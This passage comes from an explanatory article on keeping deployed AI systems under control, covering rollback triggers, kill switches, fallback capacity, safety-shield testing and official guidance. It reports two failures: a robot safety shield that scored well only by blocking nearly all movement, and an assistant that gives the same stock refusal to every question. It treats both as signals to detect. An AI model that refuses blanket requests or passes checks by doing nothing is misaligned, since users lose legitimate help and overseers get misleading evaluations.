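The threshold should also be lower than the smallest loss the operator wants to catch. If the true loss equals the threshold, the measured loss will fall below it by chance about half the time. Qin and colleagues' 15% rule left too little margin for this variation in the runs where faults caused losses only slightly above 15%.

When correct answers arrive late, the new version's behaviour can give an earlier warning. Disagreement with the old version is a poor reason for rollback by itself, because a successful repair disagrees on exactly the cases it fixes. The policy in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* instead withdraws a new model if it gives the same answer to everything while the old model's answers still vary and the two often disagree. A comparable sign in a talking assistant would be the same stock refusal to every question.

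Some failures should not wait for statistics at all. One unauthorised payment is enough reason to turn off payments and investigate.

### Kill switches and fallbacks

A kill switch has to work while other things are failing, so it should not depend on the model. Separate switches for each function let staff turn off refunds while the assistant keeps answering questions about opening hours. Designers also have to decide what happens to unfinished work. If an assistant changes a booking by cancelling the old one and then making a new one, stopping it between the two steps leaves the customer without a booking. The assistant should finish the change or restore the original booking before it stops.

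Airbnb also has a fallback for individual messages. If the large model takes more than three steps or makes an invalid request, the assistant writes a cautious answer from the information it already has. During the fallback, it cannot offer a new action or bypass the rules that send safety matters to people. The software records why it used the fallback and separates technical faults, such as timeouts, from cases where no permitted action fit, because different teams fix them. A sudden rise in either count would be a useful rollback trigger.

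The fallback also needs enough capacity. If an assistant normally passes 8% of its conversations to people, turning it off and sending them every conversation would give them more than 12 times their usual work. A recorded message or simple menu therefore has to handle most of those conversations. An older AI system can handle more of them if the operator has kept enough computers to run it. Gretz and colleagues found that four large models handled only about half as many simultaneous sessions on recorded agent work as on public sample traffic, so an operator that sized its fallback using the public samples could give it too little capacity.

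Engineers should test that a safety control leaves normal work alone as well as that it stops dangerous work. Qin and colleagues built a software shield to block unsafe robot movements and tested it with deliberately dangerous commands. On five tasks with a single arm, it removed 98% to 100% of the violations. But on those tasks and a sixth with two arms, it did so largely by replacing 75% to 100% of all commands with no movement, and the robot completed nothing. (It had little success to lose, since it completed only 2% of trials on one task without the shield, and none on the others.)

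The researchers placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, and an 8-centimetre safety margin enlarged it. Their first evaluation counted violations but not completed tasks, so a robot that never moved got an excellent score. They would have found the mistake by running a movement already known to be safe and checking that the shield allowed it. On the two-armed robot, the shield monitored only one arm and removed just 35% of the violations.

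### What official guidance requires

Australia's technical standard for government AI covers rollback most directly. *Statement 36* advises agencies to plan rollout and rollback in ways that protect data, and to move traffic gradually so that a new system is not overwhelmed. Agencies should check that a service is stable before sending users to it. If a predefined critical failure occurs, the system should return automatically to the last stable version. For other failures, a person should analyse the problem and decide what to do.

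This division is sensible because software can react immediately to a clear failure but is poorly suited to judging an ambiguous one. However, the statement is worded as advice ("should") and gives no thresholds or time limits. It also doesn't specify what a "version" includes, so an agency could restore only the model and believe it had followed the advice.

NIST, the US standards institute, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework calls for working mechanisms to replace, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who understand that they are responsible for doing so. It also calls for plans for incident response and recovery after deployment. An operator could meet these aims with a kill switch and a fallback, without being able to restore an earlier version.

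Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. It does not require rollback. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this part of the Act. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

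Many public assistants will probably fall outside the rule. A bank's digital receptionist that explains services and gives directions does not appear to be in a listed area, but one that assessed customers' creditworthiness would be. However, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that since 2 August 2026 chatbot providers have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

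Even high-risk systems may be exempt from the stop requirement for some time. According to Legal 500, these rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that introduces a high-risk system in November 2027 and makes only minor updates could therefore run it for years without a duty under the Act to provide a stop control.
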